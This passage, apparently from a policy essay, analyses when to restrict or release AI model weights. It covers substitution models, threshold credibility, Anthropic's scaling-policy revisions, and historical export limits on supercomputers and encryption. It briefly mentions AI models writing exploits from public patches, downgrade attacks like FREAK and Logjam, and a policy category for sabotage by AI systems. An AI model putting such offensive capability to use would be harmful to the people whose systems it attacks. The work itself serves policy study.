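With the original figures (b = 10, K = 0, p = 0.2, q = 1 and L = 200), the two sides are equal when (1 − s) × 40 = 10, which gives s = 75%. If a substitute is more likely than that, the authority should allow publication now.

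We can turn a lag into a value of s by assuming that an equivalent model has the same chance of appearing each month until one does. If the average wait is m years, the chance that one appears within a year is 1 − e^(−1/m).

| Average wait for a substitute | s over one year | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 months** | 95% | 2.0 | Publish |
| **6 months** | 86% | 5.4 | Publish |
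| **9 months** | 74% | 10.5 | Wait, narrowly |
| **18 months** | 49% | 20.5 | Wait |

The objection holds in this example with the lags measured in 2026, but it would narrowly fail if the lag grew to nine months. The stakes matter at least as much as the lag. If L were 2,000, as it might be for a capability that could contribute to an epidemic, waiting would be better until s reached 97.5%.

The formula is only a rough guide. It overstates the value of waiting because it ignores substitutes that appear after the year is over. If testers find a danger and the authority withholds the model, a rival may publish an equivalent the following year, so the restriction would only postpone the loss. But the formula also understates the value of waiting because it treats postponing a loss as worth nothing. Finally, b should be smaller if a substitute appears halfway through the year.

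### Commey's three groups

The variable s has the same value for everyone, but a foreign intelligence agency may have a substitute long before a hospital does, so Commey considers three groups separately. Sophisticated adversaries have the money and skill to seek out substitutes. Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who protect systems, often with few resources.

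A developer that already has a model with both harmful and beneficial uses can choose among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** people can use the model only as a hosted service or with permission.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes it later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
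- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with almost no safeguards.

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. Commey gives each group a substitution rate, λ. The chance that the group has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years. λ is the sum of separate rates for theft, distillation, black-market access and rival releases.

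Commey then scores each policy by its discounted benefits minus its discounted harms. The harm grows more than proportionally with attackers' lead over defenders, and a separate term covers irreversible one-time losses.

Restriction can lead to what Commey calls access inversion, where sophisticated adversaries have more time with the capability than defenders, after discounting. Commey shows that this happens if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders gain access. The complaint from Hugging Face's staff is a specific case of this, but access inversion doesn't by itself justify release.

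Release raises each group's chance of having the capability to 100%, so after t years it adds e^(−λt), the chance that a group with baseline rate λ would otherwise still lack the capability. With Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, release adds 39 percentage points for the adversaries after a year and 50 for the defenders. Opportunistic adversaries have hardly any other way to get the capability, so release adds nearly 100 points for them.

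The comparison between adversaries and defenders can reverse if they would obtain substitutes for the model at different rates. In one of Commey's boundary cases, sophisticated adversaries have a yearly rate of 0.2, an average wait of five years, and defenders have a rate of 1.5, an average wait of eight months. After a year, release adds e^(−0.2), or 82 percentage points, to adversaries' access and e^(−1.5), or 22 points, to defenders'. If the model is equally useful to both, the adversaries gain 3.7 times as much. An argument for release that assumes defenders would otherwise be shut out is wrong in this case, because most of them would soon have had a substitute anyway.

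### When faster substitution favours release

Commey also works out how fast sophisticated adversaries must find substitutes before open release becomes better than controlled access. In a simplified version of the model, let A be the total harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. Let D be the amount by which release would be worse than control if they could never find a substitute. With θ = D/A and a discount rate of ρ, release is better when their substitution rate is above:

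λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

Commey's baseline discount rate is 0.35. If θ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.525, so release is better if adversaries would wait less than 1.9 years on average for a substitute. If θ is 0.8, the threshold is 1.4, and release is better only if the average wait is under about nine months. If D is larger than A, which can happen when opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe, there is no threshold, and control is better even if adversaries find substitutes immediately. There is also no threshold if release is better even when adversaries have no substitutes.

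A defender-first window might seem to combine the advantages of both policies, but it gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

With Commey's baseline rates (μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95), a six-month window succeeds 60% of the time and a one-year window 70%. In another boundary case, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries only three months (λ_S = 4). A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time, and a longer one would do no better. If defenders are that slow, helping them deploy faster would do more good than lengthening the window.

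Commey ran the full model at 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs to see which policy does best overall, then repeated the runs with narrower and wider ranges for the inputs.

| Best policy | Share of combinations, main ranges | Share of combinations, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguarded open weights** | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| **Defender-first window** | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| **Controlled access** | 18.3% | 32.3% |
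| **Minimally restricted open weights** | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Controlled access won only 7.7% of the time with narrow ranges, so its share more than quadrupled with wide ones. Commey warns that the shares are not probabilities, and the paper is a preprint with assumed inputs, so the 43.6% figure is no reason to think that open release is the best policy for a particular model.

In this model, the case for controlled access depends more on how much opportunistic misuse a release would enable than on how quickly sophisticated adversaries can get round the controls. The share for controlled access rose from 2.5% to 38.2% as opportunistic misuse increased. It fell from 25.3% to 12.9% as the substitution rate of sophisticated adversaries rose from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest.

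### Do opportunistic attackers lack substitutes?

A common reply to the substitution objection is that a restriction still stops most potential attackers, who won't steal weights or distil a model, even if states and organised criminals get the capability anyway.

That is a good reply when the substitute is hard to get. It is much weaker when a rival publishes equivalent weights, because opportunistic attackers can download those too. Commey's model doesn't account for this. In its baseline, opportunistic misuse under controlled access stays permanently at 4% of its level under minimally restricted release, even though rival releases are one of the ways the other groups find substitutes. The model therefore probably overstates how long control protects people from casual misuse. It may also overstate how long control holds defenders back, since they can download the rival's weights too.

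With a lag of about six months, restricting a closed developer's weights may delay opportunistic attackers by that long, plus the time they need to find hardware or a smaller model. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a rival is certain to publish an equivalent model in six months, and there is a 20% chance that the capability is dangerous, in which case the total loss would be 200. If that loss would be spread evenly over ten years, six months of it comes to 10, so holding the model back until the rival publishes avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The delay gives up benefits of 5 at b = 10 a year, so it isn't worthwhile.

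But harm from hacking may come early. A new model can find flaws that have been in widely used software for years, and attackers can exploit each one until somebody fixes it. Suppose 150 of the 200 would come in the first six months after publication, and defenders with hosted access could fix the flaws before the rival's model arrived. Holding back then avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 150 = 30, six times what it gives up. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for this reason. Hosted access makes the preparation possible, so this argument supports delaying publication of the weights while letting defenders use the model.

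Defenders have to move quickly to benefit. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working exploits, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to find a flaw before users are protected. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

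Some repairs take much longer than six months. Around the start of December 2026, after advances in breaking codes, US agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi warns that AI will gain more capabilities that nobody planned for, and that some could be terrifying if American closed models didn't have a large lead. A lead of a few months would let the best-prepared organisations change their encryption first, but many others would still be exposed when the lead ended.

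Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and uses this to argue against restricting open models in advance. If a closed model reveals a danger, people have six months to prepare before an open model poses it. The post also predicts that a small disaster will come first and prompt governments to impose a ban. It argues that AI would make bioterrorism twice as deadly before making it a thousand times as deadly, so a minor attack would precede a major one.

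A ban at that point would be enough only if the harm from models already published were limited, which is risky to assume about pathogens. The post concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might not happen in time to serve as a warning.

### "Someone else will do it"

The objection can also be an argument about responsibility. A developer says that its own release makes no difference because its rivals will publish an equivalent model anyway. That forecast may be accurate. But if five developers each publish because they expect the other four to, each has helped make the forecast true, and the capability would not have spread if all five had held back.

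A few such developers are enough to make s high. If each of two rivals independently has a 50% chance of holding back for a year, the chance that both hold back is 25%. That makes s 75%, and waiting is then no better than publishing in the example. If each rival instead has a 90% chance of holding back, waiting is still better with up to thirteen rivals, because 0.9^13 is just over 25%.

Each release also makes later ones easier, because rivals can learn from the technical report, retrain the weights and distil the model freely. This may shorten the lag that developers cite to justify the next release. Most users lack the computing power to improve a leading model, as Astral Codex Ten points out, so the effect is mainly among companies that are already well funded. But those are the companies likely to publish a substitute.

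A related argument is that the US must not slow down because China won't. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, as saying that the US is six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". This argument is about developing models and doesn't support publishing their weights. A company can keep training new models without publishing its weights, and publishing them would give away the lead that Sacks wanted to protect.

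### What coordination would change

Rivals don't always publish as soon as they can. On 14 August, Axios reported that Z.ai was initially limiting access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed publishing the weights while it completed safety work. The wait was short, and by 16 October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model for hacking. But the delay shows that a Chinese developer with strong commercial reasons to publish was willing to wait for weeks.

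Coordination could lead developers to delay together instead of separately. If five rivals each have a 50% chance of holding back, the chance that none publishes within a year is about 3%. If an agreement raised each rival's chance of holding back to 90%, the chance that none publishes would rise to 59%, and s would fall from 97% to 41%. In the example, waiting would then avoid an expected loss of about 24, up from just over 1, and would be clearly better than publishing.

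An agreement among developers to withhold model weights would be hard to keep. The temptation to defect grows as more developers comply, because one that publishes while most hold back can win all the users who want an open model. Defection would at least be easy to detect, since nobody can publish weights in secret. Agreeing on which capabilities are dangerous enough to cover would be harder. A broad agreement would also multiply the lost benefits if it turned out to be unnecessary.

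A government can reduce s without an agreement by limiting rivals' access to chips or helping its own companies prevent distillation and theft. These measures lengthen the lag only while rivals depend on foreign hardware and models, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is already trying to switch to Huawei's chips. Governments could also apply the same tests to open and closed models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but not open ones. Until that changes, developers in the framework have reason to expect a substitute from outside it.

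## Do rules that cover too much lose their force?

Critics also argue that a threshold can cover so many harmless models that people stop taking it seriously. This is the opposite of the substitution objection, which is that a restriction covers too few developers. If these critics are right, waiting too long to loosen a threshold deprives people of benefits in the meantime and also weakens the restriction on dangerous models.

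### How a threshold could lose credibility

If a threshold covers only a few of the most advanced models, a regulator has good reason to look closely at any new model that crosses it. That reason is much weaker once dozens of ordinary models have crossed it, as Bertuzzi expected to happen in the EU during 2026. The regulator's limited staff can then give each model less attention. Developers of plainly harmless models find that nobody acts on their reports and start filling them in mechanically. Politicians hear complaints from many companies and can't point to a disaster that the rule prevented, so they become less willing to defend it.

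Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that demanding a lot of work for a modest gain in safety diverts safety staff from more important tasks. He says it also encourages people to meet the letter of a requirement instead of its spirit, and turns them against safety policies in general. This is one insider's judgement, and he was defending a decision to relax the rules.

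### Thirty models, three of them dangerous

Suppose a threshold covers 30 models, of which 3 are dangerous. The regulator then raises the threshold, so it covers only 8 models, of which 2 are dangerous. The dangerous share has risen from 10% to 25%, but the threshold no longer covers one of the dangerous models.

Raising the threshold may still be worthwhile if it makes reviews much better. If the regulator's staff have 60 months of working time a year, they can spend two months on each of 30 models or seven and a half on each of 8. The number of dangerous models they can expect to catch is the number of dangerous ones covered multiplied by the chance that a review catches one. A higher threshold therefore catches more only if it makes that chance more than one and a half times as high.

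| Chance of catching a dangerous model, 30 covered | Chance of catching a dangerous model, 8 covered | Expected number caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 70% | 0.9, then 1.4 |
| **40%** | 60% | 1.2, then 1.2 |
| **60%** | 80% | 1.8, then 1.6 |
| **70%** | 100% | 2.1, then 2.0 |

If reviewers already catch more than two-thirds of the dangerous models, they will catch fewer after the change even if their reviews become perfect.

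The regulator also has to count the benefit of freeing 21 harmless models. In the 60% case, the change lets through an extra 0.2 dangerous models on average. If each would cause a loss of 200, the expected loss is 40. If freeing a harmless model is worth 2, the total benefit is 42, so the change is barely worthwhile. If a missed model could contribute to an epidemic and the loss would be 2,000, the expected loss is 400 and the change clearly isn't worthwhile. The change is easier to justify for hosted models, because the regulator can reverse it.

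Another drawback of raising the threshold is that a regulator can no longer assume that every model below it is harmless, as was true of the old threshold. The regulator does learn more from the fact that a model is above the new one.

The regulator could instead keep all 30 models under the rule and start with a quick check of each. At half a month per model, the checks would take 15 months, leaving 45 for the 8 most worrying models, or more than five months each. If those 8 included all three dangerous models, the regulator would get most of the benefit of a higher threshold without exempting a dangerous model. But quick tests can't always tell models apart. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, which leaves the level of risk unclear.

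### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

Some established warning systems are no more precise than a rule under which only a quarter of the covered models are dangerous, though such a rule may still sound too broad. Barnes cites official figures showing that 75% of the tornado warnings the US National Weather Service issued in 2008 were false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether false alarms make later tornadoes more deadly. The share of warnings that prove false varies across the United States. Using a regression on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they estimated how casualties change with this false-alarm rate when other factors stay the same. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in the rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect persisted when they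 calculated the rate over different areas and periods.

These effects are large, but false alarms were not randomly assigned to areas, so the areas may differ in ways the model did not account for. Later research has had mixed results, with some finding little or no effect. One analysis found that a county's false-alarm rate predicted how residents responded to warnings but not their estimates of the rate. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that people notice false alarms and stop trusting the warnings.

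Even if Simmons and Sutter are right, their results don't support issuing fewer warnings. They found that false alarms and how much notice people get before a tornado have effects of about the same size on casualties. They conclude that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. A regulator that raises an AI threshold faces a similar trade-off, because it avoids false alarms but misses some dangerous models.

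A tornado warning is also only advice, which households can ignore. But the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores a rule in the AI Act, even one the developer thinks is pointless. Loss of faith should therefore weaken an enforceable law less than it weakens a warning or a company's voluntary policy.

### Classifying too many secrets

Government secrecy is a closer comparison in this respect, because officials who handle classified documents have to follow rules. In the Pentagon Papers case, US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", and he expected cynical or careless people to disregard such a system. The Nation's *The Original Sin Is We Classify Too Much* describes busy officials cutting corners, which they can excuse because they know that much of the material isn't sensitive. In the press-freedom group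 RCFP's *In defense of disclosure*, a fellow of the Hudson Institute think tank says that overclassification also makes leaks more common.

These are the opinions of informed people, with no measurements comparable to those in the tornado study. The classification system's survival also counts against part of the argument. Goitein (2023) told a US Senate committee that the modern system dates from 1940 and that every government study of the problem since then has found widespread overclassification. A rule that covers too much may lose the respect of the people who apply it but keep its political support, and it can then work badly for decades.

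Overclassification and an overly broad AI threshold may also need different remedies. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the US office that oversees classification defines overclassification as classifying information that doesn't meet the official standards, so more careful officials could reduce it. But a harmless model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does meet the EU's standard, so careful officials would still include it. The provider's right to contest the presumption helps a little, because it can exempt one harmless model without raising the threshold for all of them.

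### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows that a commitment can fail even if it covers very few models. The first version, published in September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments with a pledge to pause training or deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Version 3.0 removed this pledge on 24 February 2026.

Under its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors, or when all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has yet to match them. It presents its most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals.

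Anthropic's announcement gives three reasons. The capability thresholds proved ambiguous, and even a long laboratory trial didn't settle how dangerous its models were in biology. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models, such as protecting the weights from the most skilled state hackers, which the research institute RAND calls "currently not possible". The policy also says that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but that this had not yet happened.

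None of this is a complaint that the rule covered too many harmless models. The pledge applied to one company, and few of its models came near the thresholds. One part of the policy did resemble a false alarm. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. If unnecessary restrictions had undermined the policy, Anthropic should have wanted to drop ASL-3. Instead, it dropped the promise that might have forced it to stop and kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it could maintain even if other companies did not adopt them.

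This pattern suggests that the commitment failed because it was expensive and competitors were not bound by anything similar. Competitors weren't bound in 2023 either, but by 2026 the expensive thresholds were much closer, and Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. The policy had already allowed for reckless competitors. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a clause in the second version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to do so.

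Karnofsky explains the revision somewhat differently, mainly as the correction of design flaws, and doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He also expected outsiders to dismiss a pause based on ambiguous evidence as "crying wolf", much as critics accused OpenAI of overhyping GPT-2 when it withheld the model in 2019. On this account, the danger to credibility came from a single, very disruptive false alarm, and covering fewer models would not have removed it.

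Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that the change followed a pressure campaign by the Pentagon. The pressure may have affected the timing, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision for about a year.

### What the critics say

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but still hold Anthropic responsible for breaking it. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Anthropic used its apparently firm commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation. If he is right, the pledge did harm even before Anthropic withdrew it, because it helped displace laws that would have been harder to abandon.

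Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by thezvi, says that AI companies promise expensive safety measures for later and "renege as soon as the bill comes due". His explanation and Anthropic's both predict what happened in February 2026. The two explanations differ on what Anthropic would do if its competitors had strong safeguards and matching them required an expensive delay. Anthropic promises in its new policy to delay in that situation, but nobody has yet seen it do so.

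Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They were at first concerned that Anthropic would become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to think that it is better for the company to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour, and that the risk reports are a real improvement. But they worry that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will use Anthropic's example to weaken theirs without adding comparable reports.

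### Moving the line whenever a model reaches it

A regulator or company that loosens a threshold to protect its credibility may damage that credibility instead. Developers prepare expensive safeguards partly because they expect the threshold to hold. Suppose preparing costs 10, and a developer who reaches the threshold unprepared will lose 40 through delay if it holds. Preparing is worthwhile if the threshold has more than a 25% chance of holding. A developer who has seen thresholds hold one time in three might put the chance at 33%, and will prepare. If the next two thresholds are loosened, the record falls to one in five. The expected loss from being unprepared is then 8, less than the cost of preparing, so the developer stops preparing.

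Anthropic has loosened parts of its policy several times when they were about to matter. Anthropic (2026) records most of these changes in its log of versions:

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2024** | The interval between major rounds of testing went from three months to six | The latest round had been three days late |
| **14 May 2025** | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing weights | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 eight days later |
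| **24 February 2026** | A threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work gave way to a higher one | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old one |

Anthropic has explained each change. It found that testing every three months left too little time for thorough tests. It removed insiders from the rules' scope because the ASL-3 threat in biology is misuse by large numbers of people, which is more likely to result from a way around a model's safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees. Both explanations are plausible, but an outsider who sees three changes in the same direction, each close to a deadline or a release, has reason to expect a fourth. After the 2026 revision, Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no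 single moment sets off an alarm.

Anthropic has tightened its policy as well as loosened it. It added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could help state weapons programmes, and version 3.0 introduced a category for sabotage by AI systems. Most of the additions, however, concern capabilities its models had not yet reached.

Credibility can therefore count for or against loosening a threshold. If a pointless restriction makes people ignore the others, the authority should include that lasting damage in K, the additional cost of waiting. If loosening one threshold makes developers stop preparing for the next, the authority should count that against loosening.

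### Telling a justified revision from a retreat

An authority can loosen a threshold without leading developers to expect more loosening if they can see that its reason wouldn't apply to a dangerous model. Evidence that society has adapted, or that a better test has found less danger, qualifies. Competition does not, because it applies equally to safe and dangerous models. The 2025 change on insiders does well by this standard, since Anthropic argued that insiders added little to the risk. The 2026 change does worse because, although Karnofsky did not think that catastrophic risk from current systems was high, the company's case for dropping the pledge rested on ambiguous tests, politics and the difficulty of acting alone. Ambiguous tests are a poor reason to promise less caution because they mean nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

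Timing also affects how credible a change is. Anthropic changed its rule on insiders eight days before releasing Opus 4, and the change would have been easier to believe a year before the release. Anthropic deserves some credit for dropping the pause pledge before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, as thezvi acknowledges.

Who decides also matters. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, academics and civil society should help set and oversee thresholds, as independent bodies do for food and medicines. An outside body can also make mistakes, but it has less to gain from a particular release.

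On 30 November 2026, without the old pledge in place, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. In April, thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong about the company if it paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Six weeks is a short pause, and the company's shares jumped on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A voluntary delay can protect people as well as a promised one, but other developers and governments can't rely on it in advance.

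## What happened when earlier thresholds were raised?

US presidents loosened limits on supercomputers and encryption in the 1990s and early 2000s, OpenAI loosened limits on its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and the US Commerce Department loosened limits on AI chips in January 2026. France and Germany want the European Commission to loosen the EU's compute threshold. In each case we can ask what the decision-makers knew when they moved the limit, whether they could have moved it back, and what followed.

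| | Earlier limit | Later limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Computers sold abroad without a licence** | About 200 million operations a second (1993) | 190 billion (2002) |
| **Encryption sold abroad without a licence** | 40-bit keys (early 1990s) | Keys of any length, for most buyers (2000) |
| **Largest published version of GPT-2** | 124 million parameters (February 2019) | 1.5 billion (November 2019) |
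| **Nvidia H200 chips for China** | Officials presume that they will refuse a licence | Officials judge each application (January 2026) |
| **EU presumption of systemic risk** | More than 10^25 FLOP (2024) | Unchanged, with a proposal for 10^26 |

### Supercomputers, 1993 to 2002

A fast computer can serve a car maker or a weapons designer, so the US government required a licence to sell the fastest machines to countries such as China, India and Russia. It rated each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors at what was then the General Accounting Office, counts seven revisions of the limit between 1993 and January 2002. Together they raised it nearly a thousandfold. The later ones set these limits, in MTOPS, for China, Russia and similar countries:

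| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| **October 1995** | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| **July 1999** | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| **February 2000** | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| **August 2000** | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| **January 2001** | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| **January 2002** | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government mainly argued that computers below each new limit had become so common that nobody could control their export, and that buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked as one fast machine. GAO accepted the point about clusters, and its *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because it controlled individual machines and couldn't stop anyone from linking smaller ones. GAO objected to how little the government had found out before it chose the new limits, but it did not defend the old ones.

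A 1998 law required the president to report to Congress before raising the limit on computer exports. The report had to cover whether other countries sold computers between the old and new limits, every militarily significant use of such computers, and how those uses would affect US security. Westin (2001) told a Senate committee on GAO's behalf, in *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, that the report justifying the January 2001 increase had met only the first requirement.

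The government could have started the missing analysis with a study that the Defense and Commerce Departments sponsored in 1998. The study listed 194 militarily significant applications, and computers below the new limit could run all but four of them. The president's report drew on this study but didn't mention that figure or discuss what it would mean for the US if China or Russia could run these applications. Defense officials later gave GAO information suggesting that the military used between 300 and 500 such applications. An earlier GAO review had found that the government had never clearly stated which security interests the limits protected. Without such a statement, nobody could judge whether 85,000 MTOPS was too high or too low.

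The January 2001 change also removed a safeguard that took little effort. Exporters had been required to notify the Commerce Department before selling certain computers that were too slow to need a licence. Between February 1998 and September 2000 they sent 3,764 complete notifications. The department asked for a full licence application in 204 of these cases and didn't grant a licence in 165. It denied 12 of those applications and returned the other 153, some because of concerns about the buyer and some because information was missing. The check therefore stopped or delayed about 4% of the proposed sales. Raising both limits to 85,000 MTOPS ended this check for every computer below that level. Westin conceded that nobody could tell how much the 165 cases mattered, since the government hadn't assessed the danger.

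The US government raised the limit in January 2001 because defense officials expected foreign buyers to be able to build clusters of 85,000 MTOPS by the end of that year. If they were right, the change gave buyers in China and Russia access to that much computing power almost a year early. Nobody measured the resulting harm, which may have been very small.

The next forecast was worse. In August 2001 an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, wrote to ask for another increase. In its justification to Congress that December, the government predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002 and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was producing such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans, because there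 was little software for such powerful machines and little demand. The Commerce Department could have formally studied foreign availability, but its officials told GAO they hadn't because the industry had made its case informally.

Government departments also disagreed about whether clusters could replace high-performance computers. The State Department told GAO that the flaws in the justification didn't matter, since clusters had made control impossible. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster couldn't match a single high-performance computer. Computer experts had told GAO much the same, explaining that a cluster's performance depends on the job. The export limit was still delaying any weapons designer who needed to run a job that clusters do badly. IT World Canada reported that GAO judged the 2002 decision "analytically weak" and apparently premature.

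A president could have lowered the limit again, but could not have recovered computers that had already left the country. The US had also been unable to monitor how buyers in China and elsewhere used many of them. The policy relied increasingly on sellers to vet their customers, which had already failed at least once. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law over computers it had shipped to Russia, and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

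Time reduced some of the damage. A computer that was exceptional in 2001 was ordinary a few years later, so any advantage it gave a foreign laboratory shrank as everyone else caught up. Any advantage from having a model's weights would shrink in the same way, but an absolute ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, doesn't become less dangerous because others have caught up.

The US normally coordinated changes to the limit through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum of 33 countries. In 2002 it raised the limit without their agreement, and State Department officials told GAO that this might make it harder to reach consensus on other export questions.

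### Encryption, 1996 to 2000

In the early 1990s, US companies could easily export encryption software with keys of up to 40 bits. Anything stronger counted as a munition and needed a State Department licence, because the intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. A key is the string of bits needed to unscramble a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Websites also use a second, longer kind of key to agree on the first kind safely, and exporters had to limit those to 512 bits.

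The evidence against the 40-bit limit was unusually good. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days using computers he had access to at work. The following year a committee of the US National Research Council published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a study Congress had requested. The committee weighed the needs of police and spies against those of businesses and citizens, and concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended relaxing the controls in steps, starting with 56-bit products. No decision about supercomputers was based on a comparable study.

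The government then loosened the rules over about three years. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of that year. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export keys of any length to most buyers after a single technical review.

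None of this could be reversed in practice, because anyone who had downloaded a strong encryption program could keep and copy it, as with a model's weights. Criminals and foreign governments benefited along with banks and shoppers, and police forces have complained ever since that they can't read messages they have a warrant for. No public study shows how much intelligence the US lost because of the relaxation, or how much of that it would have lost anyway to foreign software.

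The damage the old limit did is better documented. US companies had built weak "export-grade" encryption options into their web software so they could sell it abroad. The two ends of a connection negotiate which option to use, so servers kept the weak ones to stay compatible with older browsers. Nobody needed them after 2000, but many operators never switched them off.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a user and a website could alter the opening messages of their connection so that the site offered a 512-bit export key, which flawed browsers then accepted. Breaking such a key had been a major project in the 1990s, but by 2015 it took a few hours and around $100 of rented computing. A University of Michigan scan found that more than a third of websites with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable.

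Logjam followed in May. It exploited a different method of agreeing on keys, which also had a 512-bit export version. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015), which described the attack, reported that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same large prime number. An attacker could therefore compute for a week on that prime and then break individual connections in about a minute. This put roughly 7% of the million most popular websites at risk.

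So a restriction that ended in 2000 was still making people less safe fifteen years later. This harm counts toward K, the option-value term for the lasting damage a restriction does while it is in force. It is the clearest case here of keeping a restriction too long and causing harm that lifting it didn't undo.

This case is limited evidence, however. Both attacks required control of part of the network between the user and the site, and there is no public evidence that anyone used either widely. Browser makers and server operators fixed most of the problem within months of learning about it, and could have done so at any time after 2000. The export limits also did damage in a particular way, by leading companies to build a deliberately weakened product that became part of shared infrastructure. A threshold that only delays a model's release leaves no such product behind. The parallel is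 closer if a rule leads developers to ship a weakened model for defensive work and other companies then build their security systems around it.

### GPT-2, 2019

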